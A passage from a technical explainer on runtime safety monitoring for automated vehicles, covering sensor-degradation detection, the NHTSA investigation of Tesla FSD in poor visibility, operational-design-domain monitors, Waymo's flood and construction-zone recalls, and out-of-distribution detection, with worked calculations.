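A simpler alternative is to monitor signal statistics. The detector measures contrast, the share of saturated pixels, the number of lidar returns or the strength of known radar echoes, and compares them with their usual values. Engineers can see why it raised an alarm, and it needs little or no training data. However, the harmless conditions in the right-hand column of the table above can also produce unusual values. For example, a snow-covered field has low contrast even through a clean lens. Comparing two cameras that cover the same area helps, because a low-contrast scene affects both while dirt usually affects only one. Fog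 also affects both, so this comparison can't distinguish it from a low-contrast scene.

The third approach estimates how far the sensor can still detect an object. The formula for contrast in fog provides one method. Lane markings are painted in roughly the same white, so differences in their contrast mostly reflect distance. If a marking 20 metres ahead has a contrast of 0.40 and one 40 metres ahead has 0.22, then

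β = ln(0.40 / 0.22) / 20 m ≈ 0.03 per metre

and the visibility is about 100 metres. This works only where there are markings, and worn paint or a wet patch will distort the result.

Another method uses the distances at which perception first detects objects. If parked cars normally enter the object list at 120 metres and the last ten entered at around 55, the detection range has roughly halved. This measures the range the planner depends on, including the effect of any weakness in the neural network. But the method needs objects to detect, and it leaves out those that perception missed, so it tends to overestimate the range. A second type of sensor can correct this. If the radar tracks a car from 80 metres and the camera reports it only at 45, the monitor can directly measure the camera's shortfall.

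### Why range is more useful than a label

A planner can't do much with the word "dirty". It has to choose a speed, and for that it needs to know whether the vehicle can stop within the distance it can see. Consider a lidar that detects a certain object at up to 200 metres in clear air with a clean window. The strength of the echo is proportional to

T² e^(−2αR) / R²

where T is the share of light that the window lets through in each direction, α describes the fog, and R is the distance. (The formula assumes that the object is wider than the laser beam.) The echo is just strong enough when T = 1, α = 0 and R = 200 metres. Setting the two echoes equal and taking the square root gives the remaining range:

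R e^(αR) = T × 200 m

The range is 140 metres in clear air with a dirty window that passes 70% of the light. It is about 48 metres with a clean window in fog with 100 metres of visibility, if the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light.

The vehicle can stop within R if v·t + v²/2a is at most R. A delay t of 0.5 s and the deceleration a of 4 m/s² that the European Commission sets for a minimal risk manoeuvre give the following speeds for a stationary obstacle.

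| Lidar | Label from a dirt detector | Remaining range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean window, clear air | Clean | 200 m | 137 km/h |
| Dirty window, clear air | Dirty | 140 m | 113 km/h |
| Clean window, fog | Clean | 48 m | 64 km/h |

The label puts the last two cases in the wrong order. A vehicle that stopped whenever its lidar was dirty would abandon a trip it could finish safely at city speeds, but would enter the fog at full speed. A detector with a separate fog label would avoid the second mistake, but the planner would still have no basis for choosing between 64 km/h and 30 km/h.

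The same film of dirt also affects sensors differently. Radar echoes from a small object weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a cover that passes 70% of the power each way leaves the radar with √0.7, or 84%, of its range, compared with 70% for the lidar.

The planner needs a separate range for each direction rather than one for the whole vehicle. For example, mud on a camera that faces right and backwards rules out a lane change to the right but need not slow the vehicle down in its lane. The range also depends on the object, because a truck with its lights on remains visible much farther away than a pedestrian in dark clothes. In each direction, the planner therefore needs the range for the object that is hardest to detect among those it must avoid, with a margin for errors because an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. The range for detecting an object can also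 differ from the range for recognising what it is, and NHTSA asks Tesla for both, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

### The nine Tesla crashes

NHTSA's questions come from its investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. FSD is the best-documented public case of a degradation detector under scrutiny. Unlike most automated vehicles, it uses only one type of sensor to perceive the road.

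In mid-2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone, rather than cameras and radar, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed a degradation detection system, which it delivered to new and existing cars by software update. According to Fortune (2024), nearly all other companies working on automated vehicles add radar and laser sensors to see better in the dark or in poor visibility.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that ordinary radar makes the system less safe because it adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this. Musk has a point about noise, since radar does report phantom objects and the software must then decide which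 sensor is right. But removing the radar also removes a reference for the degradation detector. In fog, all the forward cameras lose contrast together, and without radar, no other type of sensor can detect a car that they miss.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Manufacturers had to report such crashes under an NHTSA standing order. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, and the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles at the time.

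One of the four crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to the Arizona Department of Public Safety, as reported by KQED, two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with the traffic. A Tesla Model Y then struck the 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman. *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* quotes a news report that attributes the collision to the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes.

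If that is right, the case shows a weakness in relying on a human backup, because low sun can blind the driver and the cameras at the same time. An early alert could still have helped, because a driver who knows the cameras are blinded has a reason to slow down.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. The number of vehicles rose to 3,203,754 and the number of crashes to nine, with one death and one injury. In 2024 NHTSA had alleged a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but it now alleged more narrowly that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

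NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the evidence for that change. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either did not detect the degradation or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so perception and the monitor failed together.

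These crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because NHTSA's summaries don't count the drives on which FSD recognised fog or glare in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It apparently would not have changed the other six. Even in those three, the update could have affected the crash without preventing it, for example by alerting the driver half a second earlier. NHTSA was concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated",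 and said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a separate remedy for glare, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. Better use of the chip's raw signal could plausibly preserve differences that ordinary image processing loses. But it can't do the same for dense fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Several of the crashes may have involved those conditions.

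### Recognition times and alert times

The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, and several of them go to the parts of a detector described above. NHTSA asks Tesla to break the delay into separate intervals:

- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- from the first detection to an alert;
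- from the alert to disengagement.

Tesla must also say which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, NHTSA wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

The intervals matter because the driver also needs time to respond. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to notice an alert, understand the scene and press the brake. The car travels 75 metres in that time and another 75 while braking at 6 m/s². The alert must therefore come at least 150 metres before the obstacle, or five seconds away at constant speed. With only one second's warning, this driver would hit the obstacle before braking. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, neither the cameras nor the driver can see an obstacle 150 metres away, so at that speed the detector must respond to the fog itself, because an alert triggered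 by difficulty detecting a particular object would come too late.

NHTSA also asks about two Tesla components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requests the size of their training and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, the counts of correct and wrong decisions, and the thresholds. These questions suggest that both components are trained classifiers. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it introduced photon counting. This matters because a classifier trained on one kind of image may give different scores when the image processing changes, even in the same fog.

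NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real hazards as a result. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less if it often appears needlessly, but a driver looking away from the screen can miss a silent one. NHTSA asks Tesla for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

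Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is weak evidence of the document's conclusions. Electrek expects it to contain an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss, but acknowledges that the contents are unknown.

NHTSA inferred from the crash reports that drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency therefore asks Tesla whether various public statements match what the system can do, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's statement that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Drivers who believe these statements have less reason to take a yellow symbol seriously.

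### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. The company states on its website that FSD features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's North American figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features.

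Even if these figures are right, they are weak evidence of how the vehicles perform in fog and glare. If 1% of miles were in poor visibility and the collision rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate would be only 9% higher than the rate elsewhere. The overall rate could therefore be low even if the degradation detector worked badly.

A vehicle without a driver cannot rely on human supervision, and a late alarm leaves it less time to stop. In 2025 NHTSA cited the visibility investigation when it questioned Tesla about its planned robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, and asked how those vehicles would cope with sun glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow.

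Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, still lists EA26002 as an engineering analysis and mentions no recall or closure in that case. NHTSA has not finally determined that FSD's degradation detection system is defective.

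## Checking the operational design domain against written limits

An ODD monitor compares the conditions around the vehicle with the manufacturer's written limits. The comparison takes a few lines of code, but it is much harder to get a trustworthy value for every condition early enough to act on it.

### From a document to a rule

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an ODD, sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers the road and its surroundings, including road type, lanes, junctions, surface and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and fog. Dynamic elements are mainly other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Each entry in these groups is an attribute, a property that can take a value, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour.

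The standard is written in ordinary language, which a computer can't evaluate. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites its attributes in Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed. A template sets the type and valid values of each attribute, and engineers fill it in for a particular vehicle. For example, the template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer has to choose one.

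These checks catch mistakes in the document but don't yet compare road conditions with its limits. The example ODD from Skoglund and colleagues gives a lane dimension of 2.8 metres, but that entry alone doesn't show whether 2.8 is a minimum, a maximum or an exact value, so a monitor also needs a comparison sign. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines a limit as an attribute, a sign and a value, evaluated for a given time and place. In its automated valet parking example, rain is heavy from 7.7 mm per hour, snow is heavy when a light is visible over less than 500 metres, and the densest of five fog grades has less than 60 metres of visibility.

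Engineers can also derive limits from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs by fitting decision trees, which split data into yes/no branches, to simulated drives. Their printed rules show why a person has to read the result. In heavy rain at higher speeds, one branch places the vehicle inside its ODD if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside it otherwise. If that value is visibility in metres, as in their list of limits, the vehicle would leave its ODD because the air became clearer. The simulated drives may have contained too few such cases.

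Skoglund and colleagues call an operational design domain (ODD) definition restrictive if it includes only the conditions it names, and permissive if it includes everything except the conditions it names. The restrictive form is safer in principle because it excludes a flooded road even if nobody thought of flooding when writing it. But the vehicle benefits only if something measures the water. A monitor with no attribute for flooding will return "inside" under either definition if everything it does check is acceptable.

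### Where the values come from

Each attribute needs at least one source.

| Source | Suitable attributes | Advance warning | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map and position** | Road type, speed limit, tunnels, planned roadworks | Kilometres | An old map, or a position estimate on the wrong road |
| **Weather service** | Rain, snow, wind, temperature | Minutes to hours | Averages over an area miss a local shower or fog bank |
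| **Simple vehicle sensors** | Rain on the windscreen, air temperature, daylight, wheel slip | None | They measure only where the vehicle already is |
| **Perception** | Lane markings, cones, visibility, water on the road | As far as the sensors reach | It may fail in the conditions that it should report |

A clock and a position are enough to calculate when the sun will set. Most other attributes of the operational design domain have no perfect source, so a careful design uses two sources for the important ones.

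Every value also needs an expiry time. At 100 km/h a vehicle travels about 556 metres in 20 seconds, so a visibility estimate that old applies to air that far behind the vehicle.

### One rule set, worked through

Suppose an automated truck is allowed to drive on motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog. These weather limits come from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, who chose them for a car park. The truck is driving at 100 km/h in light rain, and spray from a lorry ahead hides all but the nearest lane markings. The camera needs markings at two distances to estimate visibility, so its last estimate is out of date.

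| Attribute | Limit | Source | Current value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway or slip road | Map and position | Motorway | Inside |
| Rain | Below 7.7 mm/h | Rain sensor | 3 mm/h | Inside |
| Snow | Not heavy | Camera, thermometer | None, 9 °C | Inside |
| Visibility | At least 244 m | Camera | No valid estimate | Unknown |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Camera | Visible nearby | Inside |

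The monitor can combine the results by giving "inside" the value 1, "unknown" ½ and "outside" 0, and taking the minimum:

min(1, 1, 1, ½, 1) = ½

The overall result is "unknown". If the rain then increases to 9 mm per hour, the second value falls to 0. The result becomes "outside" even though the visibility is still missing, because one violated limit is enough to produce that result.

A monitor that can report only "inside" or "outside" would have to replace the missing value with a guess. Assuming "inside" could miss a fog bank behind the spray, while assuming "outside" would end a trip whenever a lorry pulls in ahead. If the monitor can also report "unknown", the truck can, for example, slow down and increase its distance from the lorry until the markings reappear. The designers still have to limit how long it may continue like this, because otherwise it could keep driving in fog while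 the result stays "unknown".

A monitor can sometimes check a limit without knowing an attribute's exact value. For example, the position estimate may not show whether the vehicle is on the motorway or the slip road beside it, but if the limits allow both road types, the result is still "inside". The monitor should therefore test every value the attribute might have. It returns "inside" if all of them meet the limit, "outside" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do.

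Attributes can also depend on each other. At 400 metres of visibility, this truck is inside its ODD in fog but outside it in heavy snow, so the monitor can't rely on a visibility meter alone. A thermometer reading of 9 °C practically rules out snow, but at 0 °C the monitor needs a source that can distinguish snowflakes from droplets.

Separate limits can also miss combined effects, since drizzle, dusk and thin fog can each stay within their limits but together hide a pedestrian. Engineers can add rules for such combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead feed the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly. This gives the planner a graded warning, but the probability is harder to interpret than a written limit and depends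 on the accuracy of the model.

### Margins and hysteresis

Measured values contain errors, so a monitor that uses the exact limit will often be wrong near it. If the true visibility is exactly 244 metres and the errors are symmetrical, half of all readings will be above the limit. If the errors have a standard deviation of 30 metres, a margin of twice that raises the threshold for "inside" to 304 metres. When the true visibility is at the limit, only about 2.3% of readings would then pass, assuming the errors are normally distributed. However, the truck would also lose permission in some air that is clear enough.

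Even with a margin, the result can switch back and forth. If the threshold is 304 metres and six successive readings are 310, 298, 307, 295, 309 and 301 metres, the result changes five times, and each change might start or cancel a handover. Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The truck is classed as outside its domain when visibility falls below 304 metres, and as inside again only after visibility has stayed above 350 metres for a minute, so the same six readings cause one change.

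A monitor should delay only its report that the vehicle has returned to the operational design domain. If it also waits a minute before reporting an exit, it switches state less often but reports exits later, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 1.7 kilometres in that minute.

### Why an exit has to be predicted

At 100 km/h the truck covers 27.8 metres per second. If there is a driver on board who may do other things but must take over on request, and the handover takes an assumed 10 seconds, the truck covers

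27.8 m/s × 10 s ≈ 278 m

before anyone else is in control. If the driver doesn't react and the truck then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 96 metres to stop. The request must therefore come about 374 metres before the limit. A lidar with a range of 200 metres can't supply that much warning even in clear air.

A truck without a driver has nobody to hand over to, so it needs somewhere to stop before it reaches the boundary. If the last suitable lay-by is two kilometres before the boundary and the truck is travelling at 100 km/h, the decision to stop there has to come at least 72 seconds before the truck would cross the boundary.

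Some exits are easy to predict. The end of a motorway is on the map, and the time of sunset is known years ahead. For a gradual change the monitor can extrapolate. If visibility has fallen from 600 to 480 metres in the last minute, it is losing 2 metres per second and will reach the 304-metre threshold in

(480 − 304) / 2 = 88 seconds

which is enough for a handover. The calculation fails at the edge of a fog bank, where visibility can drop from 480 to 80 metres within a few seconds. A warning from a vehicle that has already entered the fog would help there, and so would a lower speed on stretches where fog is common.

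Some exits will still come without warning. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, the study of automated trucks between fixed hubs, treats them as inevitable on public roads because nobody can specify every condition in advance. When that happens, the truck begins its stopping manoeuvre outside the ODD, so the manoeuvre's designers must allow for somewhat worse conditions than the truck normally drives in.

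### When perception checks itself

The perception system estimates many of the ODD attributes that its own reliability depends on. Suppose a camera network that misses pedestrians in heavy snow also classifies the weather. If it misclassifies a snow-covered road as pale concrete, the ODD monitor can return "inside" even though the snow makes the network less reliable at detecting pedestrians.

A second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two sources each miss 10% of heavy snowfalls. If their errors are independent, both miss the same snowfall 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as snow stuck to the windscreen in front of both cameras, blinds both in 4% of snowfalls, they both miss about 4.4%. A third camera behind the same windscreen would hardly improve that figure.

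Maps and weather services do not depend on a view through the shared windscreen, but they have other problems. A weather service may place a snow shower in the wrong valley, and a map is useful only if the vehicle knows which road it is on. Some vehicles find their position by matching camera or lidar data to the map, so checking the map still depends on perception. A thermometer or a measurement of wheel slip is cruder but does not depend on what the cameras can see. For snow, it is reasonable to let any one of these sources withdraw the result "inside" and to require several to agree before restoring it. This produces more false alarms, and how disruptive they are depends on how often it nearly snows on the route.

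A remote operator can provide another check. The dependability cage of Aslam and colleagues is "connected" because it links the vehicle to a remote control centre, where an operator can assess situations that the on-board monitors flag as doubtful. The operator can use common sense to interpret a flooded underpass or a police officer's gesture, but mostly sees only what the vehicle's cameras show. If the operator looks only when an alarm sounds, they won't learn of a problem that the monitors miss. A vehicle at 100 km/h also travels 139 metres in the five seconds an operator might need to understand the scene, so remote supervision suits slow vehicles and early warnings better than sudden exits from the operational design domain at high speed.

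Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, might recognise conditions for which nobody has trained a detector. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models "zero-shot", without training them for the task. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten of each of 232 conditions, including lane markings, damaged surfaces and hail, and measured recall, the share of photographs in which a model named the main condition shown.

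GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. With all 232 labels in a single list, recall was 0.40. It rose to 0.73 when Ünal and colleagues split the task among five prompts, each written for an expert in one field such as signs or weather, and added step-by-step criteria. When they asked for the type of street first and then allowed only labels that suited it, recall fell to 0.22. They attribute this to errors in the first step that carry over into the second. An ODD monitor that chooses its weather limits by road type could make the same error.

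With the best prompt, the four models compared as follows.

| Model | Recall, all conditions | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The weather column is based on only 120 photographs, so Maverick and Gemini differ by about ten photographs, which may be chance. Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for an on-board ODD sensor that works alone. Real driving could well be harder, since they selected photographs that show each condition clearly, and most were taken in daytime. However, all four models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

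In a second test, on a public set of street images with more common objects, Gemini found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its reports were wrong. In an ODD monitor, such false reports could stop the vehicle for no reason. The best prompt also needs about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per image, plus five copies of the image, so frequent checks would take a lot of computation. For now, the researchers see the models as useful for checking a route before a vehicle drives it, when a person can correct the mistakes. On the road, a vision-language model would probably make different mistakes from the vehicle's own network, but a dirty camera lens would affect both.

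### A safety argument for heavy snow

A correct result from the monitor is only part of what makes an ODD exit safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* shows this with a safety argument, a hierarchy of claims in which evidence supports each one. At the top is the claim that a truck leaving its ODD causes no unreasonable risk. In the example the ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. Three claims support the top one:

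1. The truck determines the value of each attribute correctly, including road type and snowfall.
2. It compares those values with the permitted ones and classifies an exit as an exit.
3. An exit actually leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The researchers started from a general template that contained only the first two claims. They added the third for the truck and took its absence as a sign that the template itself needed correcting. The third claim is easy to forget because an engineer working on the monitor may consider the job done once the monitor returns "outside".

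To stop safely in heavy snow, the truck must recognise the snowfall, compare it correctly with the written limit and complete the manoeuvre. If it recognises 97% of heavy snowfalls, compares 99.9% of those correctly and completes the manoeuvre in 98% of the correctly compared cases, about 95% of heavy snowfalls end in a safe stop. Improving the comparison further would barely raise that figure.

The argument also has to hold in real winters, so the study proposes that after launch the manufacturer track both the rate of missed snowfalls and the share of triggered manoeuvres that reach a minimal risk condition. If too many snowfalls go unrecognised, engineers might find that the indicator's threshold was unrealistic, or they might have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

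Counting misses requires a record of when the snow was heavy. That record can't come from the truck's own classifier, because a truck that never recognised heavy snow would report no misses. Weather stations or people reviewing the recordings could supply it. The sample of heavy-snow encounters will be small for a long time. Even if a fleet met heavy snow 100 times and recognised it every time, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

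### Waymo's flooded road

Two recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, show how the three claims can fail separately. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected potentially untraversable water but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

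The first claim held here, at least roughly, because the vehicle recognised the water as a possible danger. It may then have failed to stop because no rule required a stop for such water on a faster road, or because another part of the software overrode that rule. Waymo's filing describes only the outcome, that the vehicle "may slow but not stop", so it does not show which of these happened.

Waymo doesn't call the event an ODD exit, and the filing gives some reason to doubt that interpretation. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" for its vehicles to exclude additional conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. If those conditions had been permitted until then, the car may have been inside its written limits when it met the water, in which case the limits were inadequate and needed to be improved. But water too deep to cross can hardly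 have been part of any ODD, so one could also argue that the car left its ODD at the water's edge and needed a better response. Waymo said that it was also working on additional software safeguards.

The new limits use weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from places and times at which flooding is likely, so they don't depend on a camera recognising water. This approach predicts exits from the operational design domain using sources outside perception. It is imprecise, since it can close a road that is still dry.

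The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that all the vehicles had received the interim measure and that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy. The interim measure apparently did not solve the problem everywhere. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets.

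A rule that made vehicles stop for all water would also stop them on passable roads. In early May a Waymo vehicle blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane passed without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A camera image shows the surface of the water but not its depth, so a puddle and a washed-out road can look alike. A safe rule therefore also needs a good source of information about depth, such as a gauge at a known low point or a map of the road's height.

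### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo says this happened because the vehicles failed to recognise the construction zone and/or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The first group of events fits the first cause, failed detection. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, vehicles in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The roadworks were planned in advance, so the vehicles could have received the same information from a closure schedule, without using cameras. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles identify and respond to closures.

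On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo again names both causes for these events but does not say which vehicles each one affected. A passenger in a May incident told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, which could fit either cause.

| Event | Did the vehicle recognise the condition? | What failed |
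|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | Yes, as potentially untraversable water | A missing rule or the response |
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | No | Detection of closure signs |
| Bay Area, 18 May | Not settled in the filing | Detection, the priority given to the construction zone, or both |

Wrong prioritisation matters for the design of an ODD monitor. A planner normally weighs risks against each other, and if a closed lane is just one of those risks, a slow car ahead may outweigh it. An ODD limit is supposed to be a condition that the planner may not trade away. There are exceptions, such as swerving into an empty closed lane to avoid a crash, which is probably right provided that the vehicle then slows down and leaves. The fault in the recall was that vehicles could continue at speed.

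Whether these were ODD exits is again open to interpretation, because Waymo does not state in the filing whether construction zones were outside the ODD. The vehicles could equally have been disobeying road closures, which would be wrong for any driver in any ODD.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The updated software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one, which is a sensible way to handle an "unknown" result. Waymo also added measures to keep vehicles out of planned construction zones and expanded the scope for remote assistance. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

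The remedy did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The count can't show whether the software had improved since May without the number of construction zones that the vehicles passed correctly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted without that figure. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state, noting that the latest incidents had come after corrective action for those in May.

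Waymo then stopped freeway operations across the United States and filed another recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles. The interim measure is to keep them off freeways, a limit that a vehicle can check against its map without recognising traffic cones. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

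## Detecting conditions that the written limits do not describe

An ODD monitor can check only the attributes listed in its written limits, so it may miss a mattress lying on the motorway. An out-of-distribution detector can catch problems that nobody listed in advance, because it compares the current sensor data with the perception model's training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

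### Three sets that only partly overlap

The aircraft-landing study *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* separates three sets of inputs: those that comply with the written ODD, those that resemble the training data, and those that the model handles correctly, which it calls the model scope. Engineers can look up the ODD, but they have to choose how similar a new image must be to the training data to count as familiar. Nobody can map the model scope completely, because that would require the right answer for every possible image.

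These invented driving scenes show how the sets can come apart.

| Scene | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Handled correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person carrying a mattress crosses a dry, well-lit street | Yes | No | No |
| A newly launched delivery van with an unusual shape drives ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian stands half hidden behind a parked car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light snow falls; the ODD excludes snow, but the training data include it | No | Yes | Yes |
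| A vehicle built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign | No | No | No |

A rule-based ODD check could flag only the snow and the Chinese sign. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag the mattress, the van and the Chinese sign. Neither would flag the half-hidden pedestrian, although the vehicle could hit her.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), the review that the Chinese sign comes from, also describes two gaps inside the ODD. A model may fail to learn a sign because few training images contain it, or because engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. More data would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

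Hodge and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which data become unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, the images look different but their meaning stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the content is new, such as a type of sign that did not exist when the model was trained. The right response can depend on the type of shift. If a sign is blurred, the vehicle can slow down and capture more images, but more images won't help if the model was never trained on that type of sign.

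### Distance between features

Before a neural network reports an object, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, its internal features. A distance-based detector records the typical features of the training images and measures how far each new image lies from them. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some features rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

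d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training images' features. The formula has the same form as the residual test for sensor faults, with the training mean in place of the predicted measurement.

Real networks have hundreds of features, most without a clear meaning. Suppose that a network has only two, one for the brightness of the road and one for the brightness of the sky. Engineers scale both so that the training images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two features have a correlation of 0.8, because sunshine brightens both. If a new image has the values a and b, the formula becomes

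d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

| Image | Road, a | Sky, b | Ordinary distance | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright road, bright sky | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Bright road, dark sky | +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 40 |

Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average. Only the image of a bright road under a dark sky exceeds 9.21, the 99% threshold for two normally distributed quantities, and triggers an alarm, because the training images rarely combine the two.

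That image could show a snow-covered road under heavy cloud or a dry road under floodlights at night. The score is 40 in both cases. If the ODD allows night driving but not snow, only the snow-covered road is outside it, and the cameras may even work better than usual under the floodlights. A high score therefore doesn't prove an ODD exit until the vehicle has also identified which condition changed and compared it with a written limit.

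A single average also describes mixed data badly. If half the training images show full daylight and half show night, the average lies near dusk, so a dusk image can get a low score even if the training data contain no dusk images. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest stored training images, but it needs more memory and computation. It also still relies on the network's features. If the network has learned to ignore everything on the road except vehicles and people, a street with a fallen branch may produce almost the same features as an empty one.

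### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The detector compares each original pixel xᵢ with the rebuilt pixel x̂ᵢ and averages the squared differences over all n pixels:

error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

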